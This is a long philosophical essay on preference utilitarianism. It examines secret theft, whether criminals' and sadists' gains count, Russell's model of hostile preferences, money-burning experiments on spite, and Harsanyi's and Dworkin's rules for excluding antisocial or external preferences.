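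Others deny that people need strict rules to rely on each other. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday. Damon wakes up on Monday with a moderate hangover, can't reach Pythias by telephone, and goes back to bed. Regan thinks common sense would excuse Damon, and that Pythias can still rely on such promises. Pythias needs only about a 50% chance that Damon will come, not 99%, for going to the restaurant to be worthwhile. Regan concludes that act utilitarians could have a workable practice of promising, and he takes promising to be typical of many similar practices.

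Property may be more fragile than a lunch date, because an owner has to rely on everyone, not just one friend. Suppose a hundred strangers pass a farmer's field, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding that taking the crop would do more good than harm. The chance that none of them takes it is only 37%. Even if every such theft raised total utility, the farmer would have less reason to plant, because that reason depends on what she will keep. Regan is probably right that people can tolerate some exceptions, but his example doesn't show that they could tolerate a general permission to steal whenever stealing does more good.

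### Everyday principles and critical thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in an essay in the same volume as Harsanyi's, keeps act utilitarianism but limits how often people should use it. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At level 2, the critical level, a person has all the facts and plenty of time. She imagines herself in the place of each person affected, with that person's desires, and gives all of them equal weight. Hare thinks this leads to judging each act by its total utility. At level 1, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as those against stealing and lying.

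Hare asks how an archangel who could do level-2 thinking perfectly would bring up ordinary children. He wouldn't teach them to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and information to do it correctly, and would deceive themselves whenever it suited them. He would give them good general principles and make sure they felt repugnance at breaking them. He would choose these principles by level-2 thinking, weighting each possible case by how likely it was to occur in the children's lives, so a case that almost never happens would have almost no influence on what he taught.

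A small calculation shows why he might leave out an exception for secret theft. Suppose that people have 100 opportunities to steal, and that only 2 of these thefts would go unnoticed and raise the total, by 0.4 each. The other 98 would come to light and lower the total by 0.1 each, because they would frighten the neighbours. People who use their own judgement recognise the 2 good cases and misjudge only one in ten of the others, so they commit about 12 thefts, of which about 10 are mistakes. The good cases add 0.8 to the total and the mistakes subtract 0.98. A flat prohibition would have done better, even though people judged about nine in ten cases correctly. Their actual error rate may be higher, because the person judging wants the money.

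For the thief who has judged correctly, Hare borrows a distinction from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. An act is right if it is in fact for the best, and rational if it was the act most likely to be right. Hare adds that a good act is one that a good person would do. On these definitions the secret theft is right, given the figures. But it would be irrational for nearly anyone, because most people who think they are in this position are wrong, and a person with a good upbringing would find it hard to do even if he were sure. Hare denies that this is an objection to act utilitarianism, even if it would sometimes take a bad man to do the right thing.

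So Hare and Harsanyi disagree about the secret theft. Harsanyi thinks it is wrong if the best public rule forbids it. Hare thinks we have good reason to feel that it is wrong, but that this feeling is no evidence against utilitarianism, since we acquired it to deal with ordinary thefts. This plausibly explains why people recoil from the case, but it gives a thief who understands the explanation little reason not to steal. He knows why his parents taught him to feel repugnance and that their reasons don't apply to this theft. Hare allows that the closer people come to the archangel's knowledge, the more they can risk acting against their principles.

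Hare also has a more direct reply. He considers a man who uses electricity during a shortage, against the government's instructions, because he is confident that others will obey. Hare admits that such cases aren't far-fetched, but he counts the secret cheating as a harm to the others and thinks their sense of justice makes it worse. By the same reasoning, a good moral education increases the loss to the victim of the secret theft.

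Her indignation would have to raise her loss to the equivalent of about $33,000. It also seems odd for her stake to depend on how indignant her teachers made her. If they had taught her to care less about small losses, the same theft would do more good. Hare suggests that we ask whether we would permit others to cheat us, and most of us would say no. But his own method requires us to take the thief's place as well as the victim's, and $500 matters about eighty times as much to the thief.

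### Refusing to count the thief's gain

The second, much quicker answer is that the thief's gain counts for nothing. The secret theft is then wrong because only the woman's loss of 0.005 counts. But we still need a reason not to count the gain.

*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli 2021) traces the dispute to the economist Gary Becker, who published an influential theory of crime in 1968. Becker treated crime as an externality, like pollution, whose net harm to society is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. In his theory, an ideal fine equals the harm offenders do plus the cost of catching them. People will then commit a crime only if they gain more than that total. Economists call the crimes that meet this condition "efficient crimes".

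Becker had a technical reason for including the offender's gain. A fine of $1,000 with a 50% chance of being caught has the same expected cost as a fine of $10,000 with a 5% chance, but the second needs far fewer police. The government could therefore keep deterring more crime, at almost no expense, by raising fines. If only the victims' losses counted, it would have no reason to stop, but when the offenders' gains count too, some crimes are worth allowing.

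In 1970 another economist, George Stigler, asked what evidence there was that society places any value on the pleasure of a murderer, a rapist or an arsonist. He thought that socially useful crimes were too rare and small to explain why punishments have limits. A better explanation is that a thief who already faces the worst possible penalty has nothing to lose by killing a witness. Stigler's question is a good one, but he chose examples that favor his side. It's much less obvious that society places no value on a poor man having another $500, since most people would be pleased to hear that he had earned it.

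Lewin and Trumbull went further in 1990 and argued that criminal gains should not count towards social welfare at all. They thought it was wrong to see criminal law as a system of prices. When society calls an act criminal, it judges that the act has no social value. The stigma is part of the punishment, and people learn from it what they may not do.

They are surely right that a fine for theft is different from the price of a ticket. But their proposal gives a strange result for the hiker. If breaking into the cabin is a crime and criminal gains don't count, saving his life counts for nothing against a broken door and a few tins of food. The law avoids this by recognising a defence of necessity, under which he hasn't committed a crime. But no one could justify that defence without first counting what he gains.

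David Friedman made a related objection in 2000. Economists hope to find out which rules are best by adding up the effects on everyone. If they first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, and ignore benefits to the undeserving, they assume the answer they were looking for, because rules against the undeserving will automatically look efficient.

This objection is effective against anyone who uses the calculation to show that theft should be illegal. It is less effective against someone who already thinks theft is wrong and only wants to know how many police to hire. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in 2007 that, for that purpose, excluding the gains mainly means that society should try harder to deter the crime, and perhaps to stop it completely.

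In 1985 Steven Shavell suggested a compromise. He observed that society seems to give little weight to benefits that consist in enjoying the victim's suffering, but more to other benefits, such as a speeding driver's benefit from arriving on time. This is a principled way to distinguish the sadist from the thief without asking whether either has broken the law. Shavell's distinction may be the most attractive in the dispute, but because it counts the thief's gain, it doesn't help to condemn the secret theft.

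A more recent proposal relies on the law. In cost-benefit analysis, a person has standing for a gain or loss if the analyst counts it. Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, argues that analysts should generally decide standing by the law and widespread social disapproval. They should therefore value stolen goods at zero to the thief, unless they are assessing whether that kind of theft should be illegal. This exception partly answers Friedman, because analysts would still count the thief's gains when evaluating the law itself.

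Zerbe's reason is that the law against theft shows that society values goods less in a thief's hands than in their legal owner's. He adds that people mind losing what they own more than they would enjoy gaining the same thing. In one example he cites, people with a right to a day's saltwater fishing demanded nineteen times as much to sell it as they would have paid to get it. A thief can't feel secure in possessing stolen goods, so he isn't as attached to them as their owner is.

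This might show that a thief usually gains less than the owner loses, but not that he gains nothing. A preference utilitarian can already count the owner's attachment as part of her loss, and the woman with $100,000 never misses the $500. Zerbe has to rely on the law, and therefore on how it assigns ownership, to conclude that the thief gains nothing.

### Who is the thief?

Suppose two people want the same coat. Taking it makes one of them a thief only if it belongs to the other. So before we can refuse to count the thief's gain, we have to know who owns the coat, and we can't learn that by measuring how much each person wants it.

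Miceli makes a similar point with an example from the economist Ronald Coase. A rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. The rancher seems to harm the farmer, but a law that stopped the cattle from straying would also harm the rancher, who would have to keep fewer of them. Coase thought the real question was which of the two should be allowed to harm the other.

In Miceli's version, the first steer is worth $40 to the rancher, the second $30, the third $20 and the fourth $10. Each does $15 of damage. The best herd has three cattle, because the fourth is worth less than the crops it eats. One possible law makes it an offence to let cattle stray, with a fine of $15 for each. The rancher then keeps three and pays the fines. The opposite law lets cattle stray and makes it an offence for the farmer to kill them, with a fine equal to what the steer was worth to the rancher.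 If the rancher starts with four, the farmer kills the one worth $10 and puts up with the rest. Both laws lead to a herd of three, but the offender is the rancher under the first law and the farmer under the second.

If catching an offender costs money, the laws are no longer equally good. Miceli adds the cost of catching an offender to each fine and calculates the net benefit:

| The offence | Enforcement is free | $3 per offence | $6 per offence |
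|---|---|---|---|
| Letting cattle stray | $45 | $36 | $28 |
| Killing stray cattle | $45 | $42 | $40 |

It is better here to make killing cattle the offence, because the best herd size is closer to four than to zero and the farmer has to commit fewer offences to reach it. Miceli sees this as a morally neutral way to decide what should be a crime, and it is a sensible way to save on policing. But when enforcement is free, the total is the same under either law, and the choice still matters a great deal to the two neighbours. Suppose whoever suffers the harm receives the fine. Under the first law, the rancher ends up with $45 and the farmer breaks even. Under the second, the rancher ends up with $100 and the farmer loses $55.

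If the farmer is poorer, a preference utilitarian would favour the first law, since the money matters more to him. She can therefore choose between systems of ownership even when Miceli's total is the same under both. But to do so she must count both neighbours' preferences before she knows which of them is the offender.

Asking how much each person would pay doesn't help, because the answer may depend on who already owns the thing. Zerbe imagines a newly discovered redwood forest. A loves its beauty, and B wants its timber. A would demand $1,000 to give up the forest if she owned it, but would pay only $200 for it if she didn't. B values it at $500 either way. So whichever of them starts out owning the forest won't sell it to the other, and therefore looks like the person who should have it.

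Zerbe solves this by weighting each figure by how far the person regards the forest as already hers. If A and B have equal claims, A's value is half of $1,000 plus half of $200, or $600, and she gets the forest. If her claim is only 30%, her value falls to $440 and B gets it. This is reasonable for a disputed title, but it works only because people already have views about who owns what. Part of the gap between $1,000 and $200 may also reflect A's budget rather than her preferences, so measuring utility instead of money would narrow the gap, but wouldn't close it if owning a forest makes people love it more. Zerbe notes that someone who possesses a thing for long enough tends to value it as an owner does, and this is presumably true of thieves too.

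The legal scholar Frank Michelman is even more sceptical. He argues in *Ethics, Economics, and the Law of Property* that economic reasoning from verifiable facts doesn't establish even a presumption in favour of private property. If he is right, Harsanyi's argument needs both facts about incentives and a moral premise about how to compare and add up the interests of the people who would live under different rules. Utilitarians have such a premise and can use it to argue for property. But property is then a conclusion of their theory, so they can't use it at the start to decide whose preferences count.

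### Laws that punished rescue

Anyone who uses the law to decide who owns what has to consider what happens when the law is unjust. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped others escape from slavery. If a woman escaped from a plantation and a farmer hid her in his barn, she was still legally the slaveholder's property, and the farmer was helping to deprive him of it.

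If gains from breaking the law don't count, then neither the farmer's satisfaction at saving her nor her freedom counts, but the slaveholder's loss counts in full. By this calculation, the rescue is wrong for the same reason as the secret theft.

Zerbe's exception helps a little, because an analyst who is asking whether to repeal the law may count what the lawbreakers gain. But it doesn't settle whether the enslaved people have standing, and Zerbe thinks economics can't settle that. If slavery is legal, he argues, abolishing it requires compensating the slaveholders, and he believes that those in the American South would have demanded a very large sum. If that sum was more than other people would have paid, abolition passes the test only if the analyst counts the harm slavery did to the enslaved. But counting that harm, he says, assumes that they have standing, so the question belongs to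 ethics.

It does belong to ethics, and here preference utilitarianism gives a clear and correct answer. Enslaved people had preferences, often very strong ones, and those preferences count whether or not a court recognizes them. A rule about standing seemed to improve the theory because it protected a rich woman from a thief, but it would also have excluded enslaved people's preferences, the most important consideration in judging slavery.

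Lewin and Trumbull could reply that the law of 1850 was a mistake and that morality, rather than the label "criminal", determines whose gains count. Nobody can own another person, so the farmer wasn't a thief, whereas the rich woman does own her $500. This gives the right verdict in both cases, but it relies on an account of rightful ownership that doesn't come from anyone's preferences. Someone who accepts it may well have a better moral theory, but she no longer relies on preferences to decide the cases that the preference theory got wrong.

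Miceli draws the opposite lesson, that lawbreakers' gains should always count. He mentions Henry David Thoreau, who spent a night in jail because he wouldn't pay taxes to a government that condoned slavery. Miceli points out that a majority vote doesn't register how strongly people feel, but a person who breaks a law and accepts the penalty shows that he feels strongly. When many people openly break the same law, as they did with racial segregation laws, this may be a sign that values are changing and that the law should change too.

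This is right about what disobedience can reveal, but Miceli's standard doesn't distinguish Thoreau from a burglar. Each commits an efficient crime if he gains more than others lose. Miceli also describes rational lawbreaking as legitimate if the person is willing to pay the price, but the woman who escaped from the plantation had no money to pay a fine equal to the slaveholder's loss, however much she wanted to be free. Miceli grants that counting everyone's values without judging them seems to be a moral position itself. A preference utilitarian already holds that position, and she has the advantage of measuring the strength of a preference by something other than money.

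She can also combine the two answers. When she chooses rules of ownership, she counts everyone's preferences, including those of people who would like to take what others have and those of people whom existing law treats as property. A rule that allowed slavery would do very badly by that standard. Once she has chosen the rules, people can apply them without counting the thief's gain again. This meets Friedman's objection, because she counted the gain before she called anyone a thief. She still has to tell the man with $1,000 to leave the $500 alone, although this one theft would raise the total. She also has to count the sadist's preference for his victim's pain when she chooses the rules.

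## Preferences for another person's harm

A preference utilitarian choosing property rules can easily count a thief's preference. The thief wants money, like everyone else, and there are usually better ways for him to get it. A sadist is more difficult because only his victim's pain will satisfy him. Many utilitarians hope that the victim will always lose more than the sadist gains. That depends on how many people want the victim to suffer and how strongly, and a simple model shows when their combined gain would exceed the victim's loss.

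### When hatred reverses the total

The computer scientist Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a robot that tries to maximise the combined utility of two people, Alice and Bob. Each has some intrinsic well-being, w, which depends on things like warmth, food and safety. Each may also care about the other's well-being, so that

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

U(Bob) = w(Bob) + d × w(Alice)

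If c is positive, Alice is kind to Bob. If it is zero, she doesn't care about him, and if it is negative, she wants him to do badly. At −0.1, she would give up one unit of her own well-being to deprive Bob of anything over ten. The sum of their utilities is

(1 + d) × w(Alice) + (1 + c) × w(Bob)

So Alice's feelings about Bob change how much his well-being counts. Few people hate anyone enough to make that person's well-being count negatively, because this would require a coefficient below −1, meaning that Alice would give up a unit of her own well-being to deprive Bob of less than one.

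But Bob may have more than one enemy. If we add more people to Russell's model, the weight of Bob's well-being in the total is

1 + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where c₁ is the first person's coefficient towards Bob, c₂ the second person's, and so on. Ten people at −0.1 reduce his weight to zero, and twenty reduce it to −1. If Bob then loses 10 units of well-being, each of the twenty gains 1, and the total rises by 10. If he loses 100 units, the total rises by 100.

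This is worse than the earlier example, in which each person who wanted a harmful act gained a fixed amount, so a more serious harm was harder to justify. Here, the twenty gain in proportion to what Bob loses, so if a small harm to him raises the total, a greater harm raises it more. Redistribution from rich to poor stops raising the total once the two have equal wealth, but in this model hurting Bob more always raises the total. A more realistic model might include a limit, since people probably tire of cruelty, but the limit would be the point at which the twenty no longer wanted to hurt him more.

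Hatred can change who gets help even below the threshold. If only five people have a coefficient of −0.1, Bob's weight is 0.5. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller, which would spare Bob 10 units of suffering or Carol 6. Nobody has any feelings about Carol, so her relief counts as 6, while Bob's counts as only 5 because five people dislike him. The total is therefore higher if the doctor gives Carol the dose.

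Friends can protect him. Two friends at +0.5 would offset ten of his twenty enemies and bring his weight back to zero. Most of us accept that affection can matter in this way. Russell points out that if Bob cares about a selfish Alice, the robot will typically leave him with less well-being than her, and he won't object. This may seem less unfair if, as Russell suggests, we suppose that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. But it is hard to accept that a stranger should have less protection from cruelty because he has no friends in town.

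### Envy and pride

Envy has a similar effect. If Alice envies Bob, she loses utility in proportion to his lead over her:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) − e × [w(Bob) − w(Alice)]

This is the same as (1 + e) × w(Alice) − e × w(Bob), so Bob's well-being enters her utility with a negative coefficient, as it would if she were a sadist. Russell shows that pride, meaning pleasure in being ahead of someone else, works the same way. He thinks envy and pride are much more common than sadism. He retells the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of meeting a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The man had lost his house, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. One remark, perhaps a bitter joke, is not much evidence, but most people will recognise a milder version of the feeling.

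One difference between envy and sadism appears only when we add up everyone's preferences. If Alice envies Bob, some weight moves from his well-being to hers. If everyone envies everyone else equally, these changes cancel out and each person's weight is 1 again. Sadism reduces the victim's weight without increasing anyone else's. Suppose two gangs have twenty members each, every member has a coefficient of −0.1 towards each member of the other gang, and none of them cares about anyone else. If a disaster lowers the well-being of all forty people by 10 units each, every member loses 10 but gains 20 from the other gang's misery, so they would all prefer the disaster. People who merely envied one another would not, because it would leave the gaps between them unchanged.

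### Hare's fanatic

A utilitarian can accept this arithmetic but reply that real victims have far more at stake than the people who wish them ill. R. M. Hare needed such a reply. He held that anyone who says a person ought to be hurt must be willing to say the same if he were in that person's place. Most sadists can't say this, since they don't want to be tortured. But as the blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) explains, a Nazi could be so committed to his cause that he would call for his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. Hare can't reject this fanatic's view as inconsistent.

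Hare answered the fanatic who wants to exterminate a group of people by appealing to the strength of the victims' preferences. When the fanatic imagines himself in a victim's place, he has to take on that victim's desire to live at its full strength, and do the same for every other victim. His own ideal is then one preference among many. It could prevail only if he wanted the extermination more than all the victims together wanted to live, and Hare thought no actual person wanted it that much.

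This answer works less well against a popular movement than against one fanatic, because many small gains can add up to more than one large loss. If the persecution of a minority has more than a hundred supporters for every victim, the supporters' preferences outweigh the victims' even if each supporter cares only a hundredth as much about it as a victim does.

A utilitarian would rightly also count the grief of the victims' families and the fear of everyone who might be next. In any real persecution these losses are enormous. But the supporters' satisfaction still counts in favour of the persecution.

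### The sadistic superhero

Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, thinks that even a guarantee that the victims' losses would always exceed the sadists' gains would miss the point of the objection. Critics of utilitarianism imagine a large crowd enjoying a torture to make it vivid that utilitarianism counts even a single sadist's enjoyment as good. On that view, if he enjoyed the torture a little more, it would be a little closer to being permissible.

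In Law's best example, a superhero fights crime and sometimes has to hurt criminals. He never hurts them more than necessary, but he enjoys it. Law compares his world with one in which a superhero does the same things but takes no pleasure in them. The criminals suffer equally in both worlds and the public is equally safe. The only difference is the first superhero's extra pleasure, and there is no extra harm to weigh against it, so a utilitarian who counts that pleasure must say that his world is better. Law thinks most people will find this hard to believe.

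A preference theorist might reply that the two superheroes want different things, and that the world doesn't get better when someone acquires a new preference and then satisfies it. But we can change the example so that the preferences stay the same. Suppose the superhero must injure one of two equally guilty men, who would suffer equally, and he hates one of them. Nobody else cares which man he injures. Total preference satisfaction is then higher if he injures the man he hates. It seems more natural to say that his hatred gives him no reason at all to injure that man, or that somebody else should make the choice.

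Sen and Williams's general explanation for results like this is that a utilitarian who knows how an action affects the sum of utilities doesn't need to know who is doing what to whom. The superhero's satisfaction therefore counts in the same way as a criminal's relief at being spared.

The utilitarian can reply that people have good reason to distrust anyone who enjoys inflicting pain. Such a person will usually inflict more than he needs to, and a story in which he never does is hard to believe. This distrust probably explains much of our reaction, and it is a good reason not to give a sadist the job. But it doesn't explain why his pleasure would be worthless if he inflicted only the pain the job required. It isn't absurd for a utilitarian to call that pleasure a small good in a bad situation, but she then has to say the same about the pleasure of every onlooker who enjoys watching torture.

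### Does the sadist gain anything?

She could avoid this if sadists gained nothing from other people's pain. The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre argues that they gain nothing because well-being requires self-respect, self-respect requires respect for others, and a sadist who enjoys someone's pain fails to respect that person. Law replies that a racist can get plenty of self-respect from being honest in business and kind to his family. He might have deeper self-respect and a better life if he respected everyone, but that doesn't mean he gains nothing from the life he has.

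Law imagines three people near a public torture. A good person sees it and is sickened. A sadist sees it and enjoys it. A second sadist would have enjoyed it but walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the good person has the best life of the three. But both sadists lack whatever she gets from being good, and only the first has enjoyed himself, so it is hard to deny that he is better off than the second. We can suppose that both men are already as depraved as they could be, so that watching does not make the first more depraved.

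Some sadists, perhaps many, hate themselves afterwards, but their guilt is a further effect of what they did. It doesn't show that the pleasure was worthless, and it would be a strange reason for thinking that torture is wrong.

Law's argument is about pleasure, but on a preference theory, a sadist can gain from suffering he never hears about. If the sadist who walked past wanted people to suffer, he gained as much from having that desire satisfied as the one who watched.

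The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that there are others in agony and is delighted by the thought. Smart thought this universe was better than one in which the same being grieved over the imaginary agony, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. Law notes that Smart meant the example to support utilitarianism but that it often has the opposite effect.

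The deluded sadist feels pleasure, but his preference is not satisfied, because he wants real people to suffer and none do. The passer-by gets no pleasure, even though his preference is satisfied. Hedonists and preference theorists therefore disagree about both men. A preference theorist can say that the deluded sadist gains nothing from his delusion, except to the extent that he also wants to enjoy himself.

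Real sadists are harder for a preference theory to deal with than for hedonism. A hedonist could give a sadist actors or a convincing simulation, and the sadist would get all his pleasure without hurting anyone. On the preference theory, the fake would leave his main preference unsatisfied, because he wants someone to really suffer. For the same reason, the theory implies that people who want real friends gain little from imaginary ones.

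### Would a well-informed person be cruel?

Some people hope that cruelty depends on ignorance. If only informed preferences count, and no informed person would want others to suffer, then the coefficients in Russell's model would never be negative.

A forum post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, defends a hope of this kind. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what someone would want if he knew more and thought better. The post considers a Putin who has everything he wants, is under no pressure to keep control of Russia, and can make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes. Many people assume that he would still do terrible things, and the post suggests that much of this belief comes from the way people talk about political enemies and from the idea that someone who is evil in some ways must be evil in all.

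This is a reasonable warning, but it involves changing much more than what Putin knows. A ruler who jails his rivals to stay in power has no need to jail them once his power is secure, because their suffering was a side-effect harm. If he also wanted them to suffer for its own sake, security would not change that, and it isn't obvious that new facts would either.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street have discussed an imaginary version of Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, who illustrates the difficulty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and he is perfectly consistent and makes no factual mistakes. He tortures his victims because he knows exactly how much they suffer. Street accepts that such a man would have reason to torture people, given what he values.

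The usual conditions for consistent preferences don't rule him out. Suppose his utility is his own well-being minus half of everyone else's. He can rank any two outcomes, his rankings are never circular, and his choices among gambles are as consistent as anyone's. He could even pass Harsanyi's test of imaginative empathy, because he can imagine a victim's life in full detail and still want her to have it. Refusing to call him rational would be the kind of stipulation that Greaves and Lederman warned against.

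One can fairly reply that nobody is like Caligula, and that actual hatred often depends on lies about its victims. Better information would surely reduce that hatred, but reducing it would not be enough to remove the problem. If learning the truth cut every coefficient towards Bob from −0.1 to −0.05, his twenty enemies would bring his weight to zero rather than −1, and another twenty like them would bring it back to −1.

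### How common is spite?

If very few people want to hurt others, preference utilitarians could treat the threshold as unimportant in practice. Economists have tried to measure how common this desire is by letting people destroy each other's money.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran one of the first such experiments, with 116 people, most of them students. They played in groups of four and couldn't see each other. Everyone began by betting with money from the experimenters. Two players in each group received more to bet with and later an extra gift, because their family names came first in the alphabet. They ended up with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player could then "burn" the others' money, paying between 2p and 25p for every pound burned and earning nothing from it. 62.5% of the players did so, and on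 average players had nearly half their earnings burned.

If spite alone explained this, a player who paid 25p to destroy a pound would have a coefficient of −0.25 or lower, assuming money mattered equally to both players. Five such people would be enough to make someone's well-being count against him.

But the burning has other possible explanations. Players with less money burned gifts more readily than winnings, which suggests they objected to an unfair advantage. Richer players may have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs. Some players may have misunderstood the rules, though Zizzo and Oswald found almost the same rate of burning when they excluded those who seemed confused.

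Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, dealt with expected retaliation by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. If a player's decision counted, nobody else's did, so she had nothing to fear from the others. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. Fear of losing money can't explain this, but a sense of unfairness might.

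Later researchers gave both players the same amount, so there was no inequality to correct. In a typical game, each has $10 and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. According to Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, Sebastian Prediger and colleagues found that about 23% of herders from productive rangeland in southern Namibia destroyed their partner's money, compared with 40% of herders from poor rangeland. Hardship may make people more spiteful or lead them to expect worse of each other.

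In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh tried to isolate spite by letting players hide that they had destroyed, or "burned", a partner's money. In the hidden version of the game, players could also lose money by chance, so they couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová report in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (2025) that Abbink and Sadrieh found more burning when players could hide it. In a similar experiment by Abbink and Herrmann, the rate rose from 10% to 25%. These results look like evidence that many people enjoy hurting others when they can get away with it.

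Staněk and colleagues tested that interpretation with 300 students. Each had 60 Czech crowns, worth about €2.30, and could destroy 30 of a partner's crowns for free. Only 8.6% did so. Being able to hide it made no significant difference, although the experiment was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

The students then made more decisions, which helped to reveal their motives. They said what they would do if their partner had burned money and if he hadn't. They could also burn the money of a richer person who had no decision to make. A spiteful student would burn money every time. Someone who disliked inequality would burn the richer person's money, but someone who only wanted to retaliate would leave it alone.

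| Type | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never burned in these further decisions | 45.3% |
| Returned harm for harm | 45% |
| Disliked inequality | 6% |
| Spiteful | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

The spiteful group had only five people. The true number may be smaller, since burning money cost the students nothing and an indifferent student could have done it for no particular reason. On the other hand, the partners were anonymous strangers and little money was at stake, as 60 crowns was about half an hour's pay for unskilled student work. People who would never hurt a stranger may still hate a particular neighbour or an ethnic group.

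Staněk and colleagues don't consider the 45% who returned harm for harm antisocial, because they leave peaceful partners alone. But they played each game only once, and burning the partner's money couldn't get theirs back or teach him to behave better next time. They seem to have wanted him to lose money because he had taken money from them. In Russell's terms, their coefficient became negative once they had been wronged.

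People often blame the wrong person, which gives some support to the hope that better information would reduce cruelty. Edge cites research by Edward Miguel in rural Tanzania, where killings of supposed witches double when crops fail. The victims are typically elderly women, killed by relatives who blame them for the failure. If the relatives knew what had ruined the crops, they would have no reason for revenge, but they might still want one less person to feed.

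But sometimes people blame the right person. Suppose twenty householders know that a certain man burgled their homes, and each now has a coefficient of −0.1 on his well-being. His well-being then has a net weight of −1, so the total keeps rising as he suffers more, even well after the punishment is severe enough to deter him and everyone else.

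## Leaving hostile preferences out of the count

A preference utilitarian can stop the burglar's ideal punishment from growing without limit by refusing to count the householders' wish that he suffer. His well-being then keeps its full weight of 1, however many people hate him. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for excluding such wishes. Under all of them, a sadist's wish for his victim's pain doesn't count in itself, but the rules differ on love, envy and revenge, and their proponents give different reasons for excluding any preferences.

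### Goodwill and malice

Harsanyi proposed the best-known rule in 1977, in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He starts from people's informed preferences and removes those he considers clearly antisocial, listing sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He grants that a fully informed person who reasons carefully may still want to be cruel, and he holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. So in his view a sadist may really gain from his victim's pain, but that gain doesn't count toward the social total.

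Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences because he thinks utilitarians' obligations to other people come from "general goodwill and human sympathy". He argues that goodwill towards one person can never oblige me to help him hurt someone else out of sheer malice. The malicious man still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality. He loses only the claim to have his cruelty satisfied, and keeps his claim to food, medicine and protection from other sadists.

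This fits the way people treat their friends. If a friend asks for help in humiliating a colleague, most of us would refuse without estimating how much he would enjoy it. But goodwill towards the colleague also explains the refusal. Goodwill towards both of them might lead us to weigh the friend's enjoyment against the colleague's humiliation, the calculation Harsanyi wants to avoid. So he also needs to claim that wishing someone well doesn't include wishing that his malice succeeds. That is plausible but awkward for a preference theorist, because on her theory a person does well by getting what he wants.

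The argument also seems to apply to the thief. No amount of goodwill towards a thief obliges me to help him rob a stranger. Yet greed isn't on Harsanyi's list, and he could hardly add it, since most people work partly because they want money. So either the argument from goodwill excludes more than Harsanyi intended, or our reluctance to help the thief has another source, such as the stranger's right to her money.

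Harsanyi knew that he had no general test. In a note he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we are morally obliged to respect only people's legitimate interests. Malice would be an illegitimate interest, and the thief's interest in the wallet could presumably be another. But Nelson never gave a clear criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory one would be a major step forward for utilitarian ethics, but he left it for another occasion.

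### Dropping every preference about other people

Dworkin's rule is much broader. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, people have a right to equal consideration and respect, which requires us to count their preferences about what they themselves do or get, but not their external preferences, which are about what others do or get. Dworkin thought counting external preferences was a form of double counting. Suppose some people in a town want a swimming pool because they like to swim, and others never swim but want the swimmers to have one. If the town counts both groups, the swimmers have more support than their own preferences provide.

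The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this argument in a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. Hart points out that the town counts nobody's preference twice. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. The non-swimmer has a single preference about the pool, and if the town ignores it, he counts for less than his neighbours.

Hart also mentions the 1967 English law that legalised some homosexual relationships. Heterosexuals with nothing to gain personally may well have tipped the balance towards reform, against other heterosexuals who opposed it. Dworkin's rule would have ignored both groups' preferences and could still have supported the reform, because homosexuals had a strong personal interest in it. But Hart's example makes it hard to believe that counting the heterosexual reformers' preferences was unfair to their opponents.

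A hostile external preference adds no support to anyone else's preference, so the charge of double counting doesn't seem to apply. Hart thinks Dworkin then relies on a different argument, that people who lose a liberty because others despise their way of life are treated as inferiors. If so, the problem is contempt, which a preference about other people needn't express. Hart adds that even a hostile majority may not be saying that the minority matters less. The majority may think a way of life is sinful and want to save people from it, or the minority may lose simply because it has too few votes.

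Dworkin's argument is stronger when applied to people's well-being instead of their votes. In the linear model, two devoted friends with coefficients of +0.5 each double the weight of Bob's well-being, and ten enemies with coefficients of −0.1 each reduce it to zero. The coefficients work like votes on how much Bob matters, but a utilitarian who thinks that everyone matters equally has already answered that question. If she drops all external preferences, each person's weight is exactly 1.

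Leaving out all external preferences, meaning preferences about how other people fare, removes love as well as hostility. Suppose a mother takes a second job that lowers her own well-being by 5 and raises her daughter's by 4. She cares twice as much about her daughter's well-being as about her own, so she gains 8 − 5 = 3, and the total for the two of them rises by 3 + 4 = 7. If we leave out the mother's love, she loses 5, her daughter gains 4, and the total falls by 1. A planner who followed this rule would treat the second job as a small loss that public policy should discourage, although mother and daughter both prefer it. Harsanyi's later theory also removes external preferences from the social total, so it has the same problem.

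It can also be hard to tell which preferences are external. A sadist might say that he only wants to hold the whip, which is a preference about what he does himself. A white man's wish for all-white company is also about his own life, but Dworkin treats it as external because it depends on his prejudice against black people. The sadist's wish to hold the whip depends on his wish for the victim to suffer, so it would count as external for the same reason.

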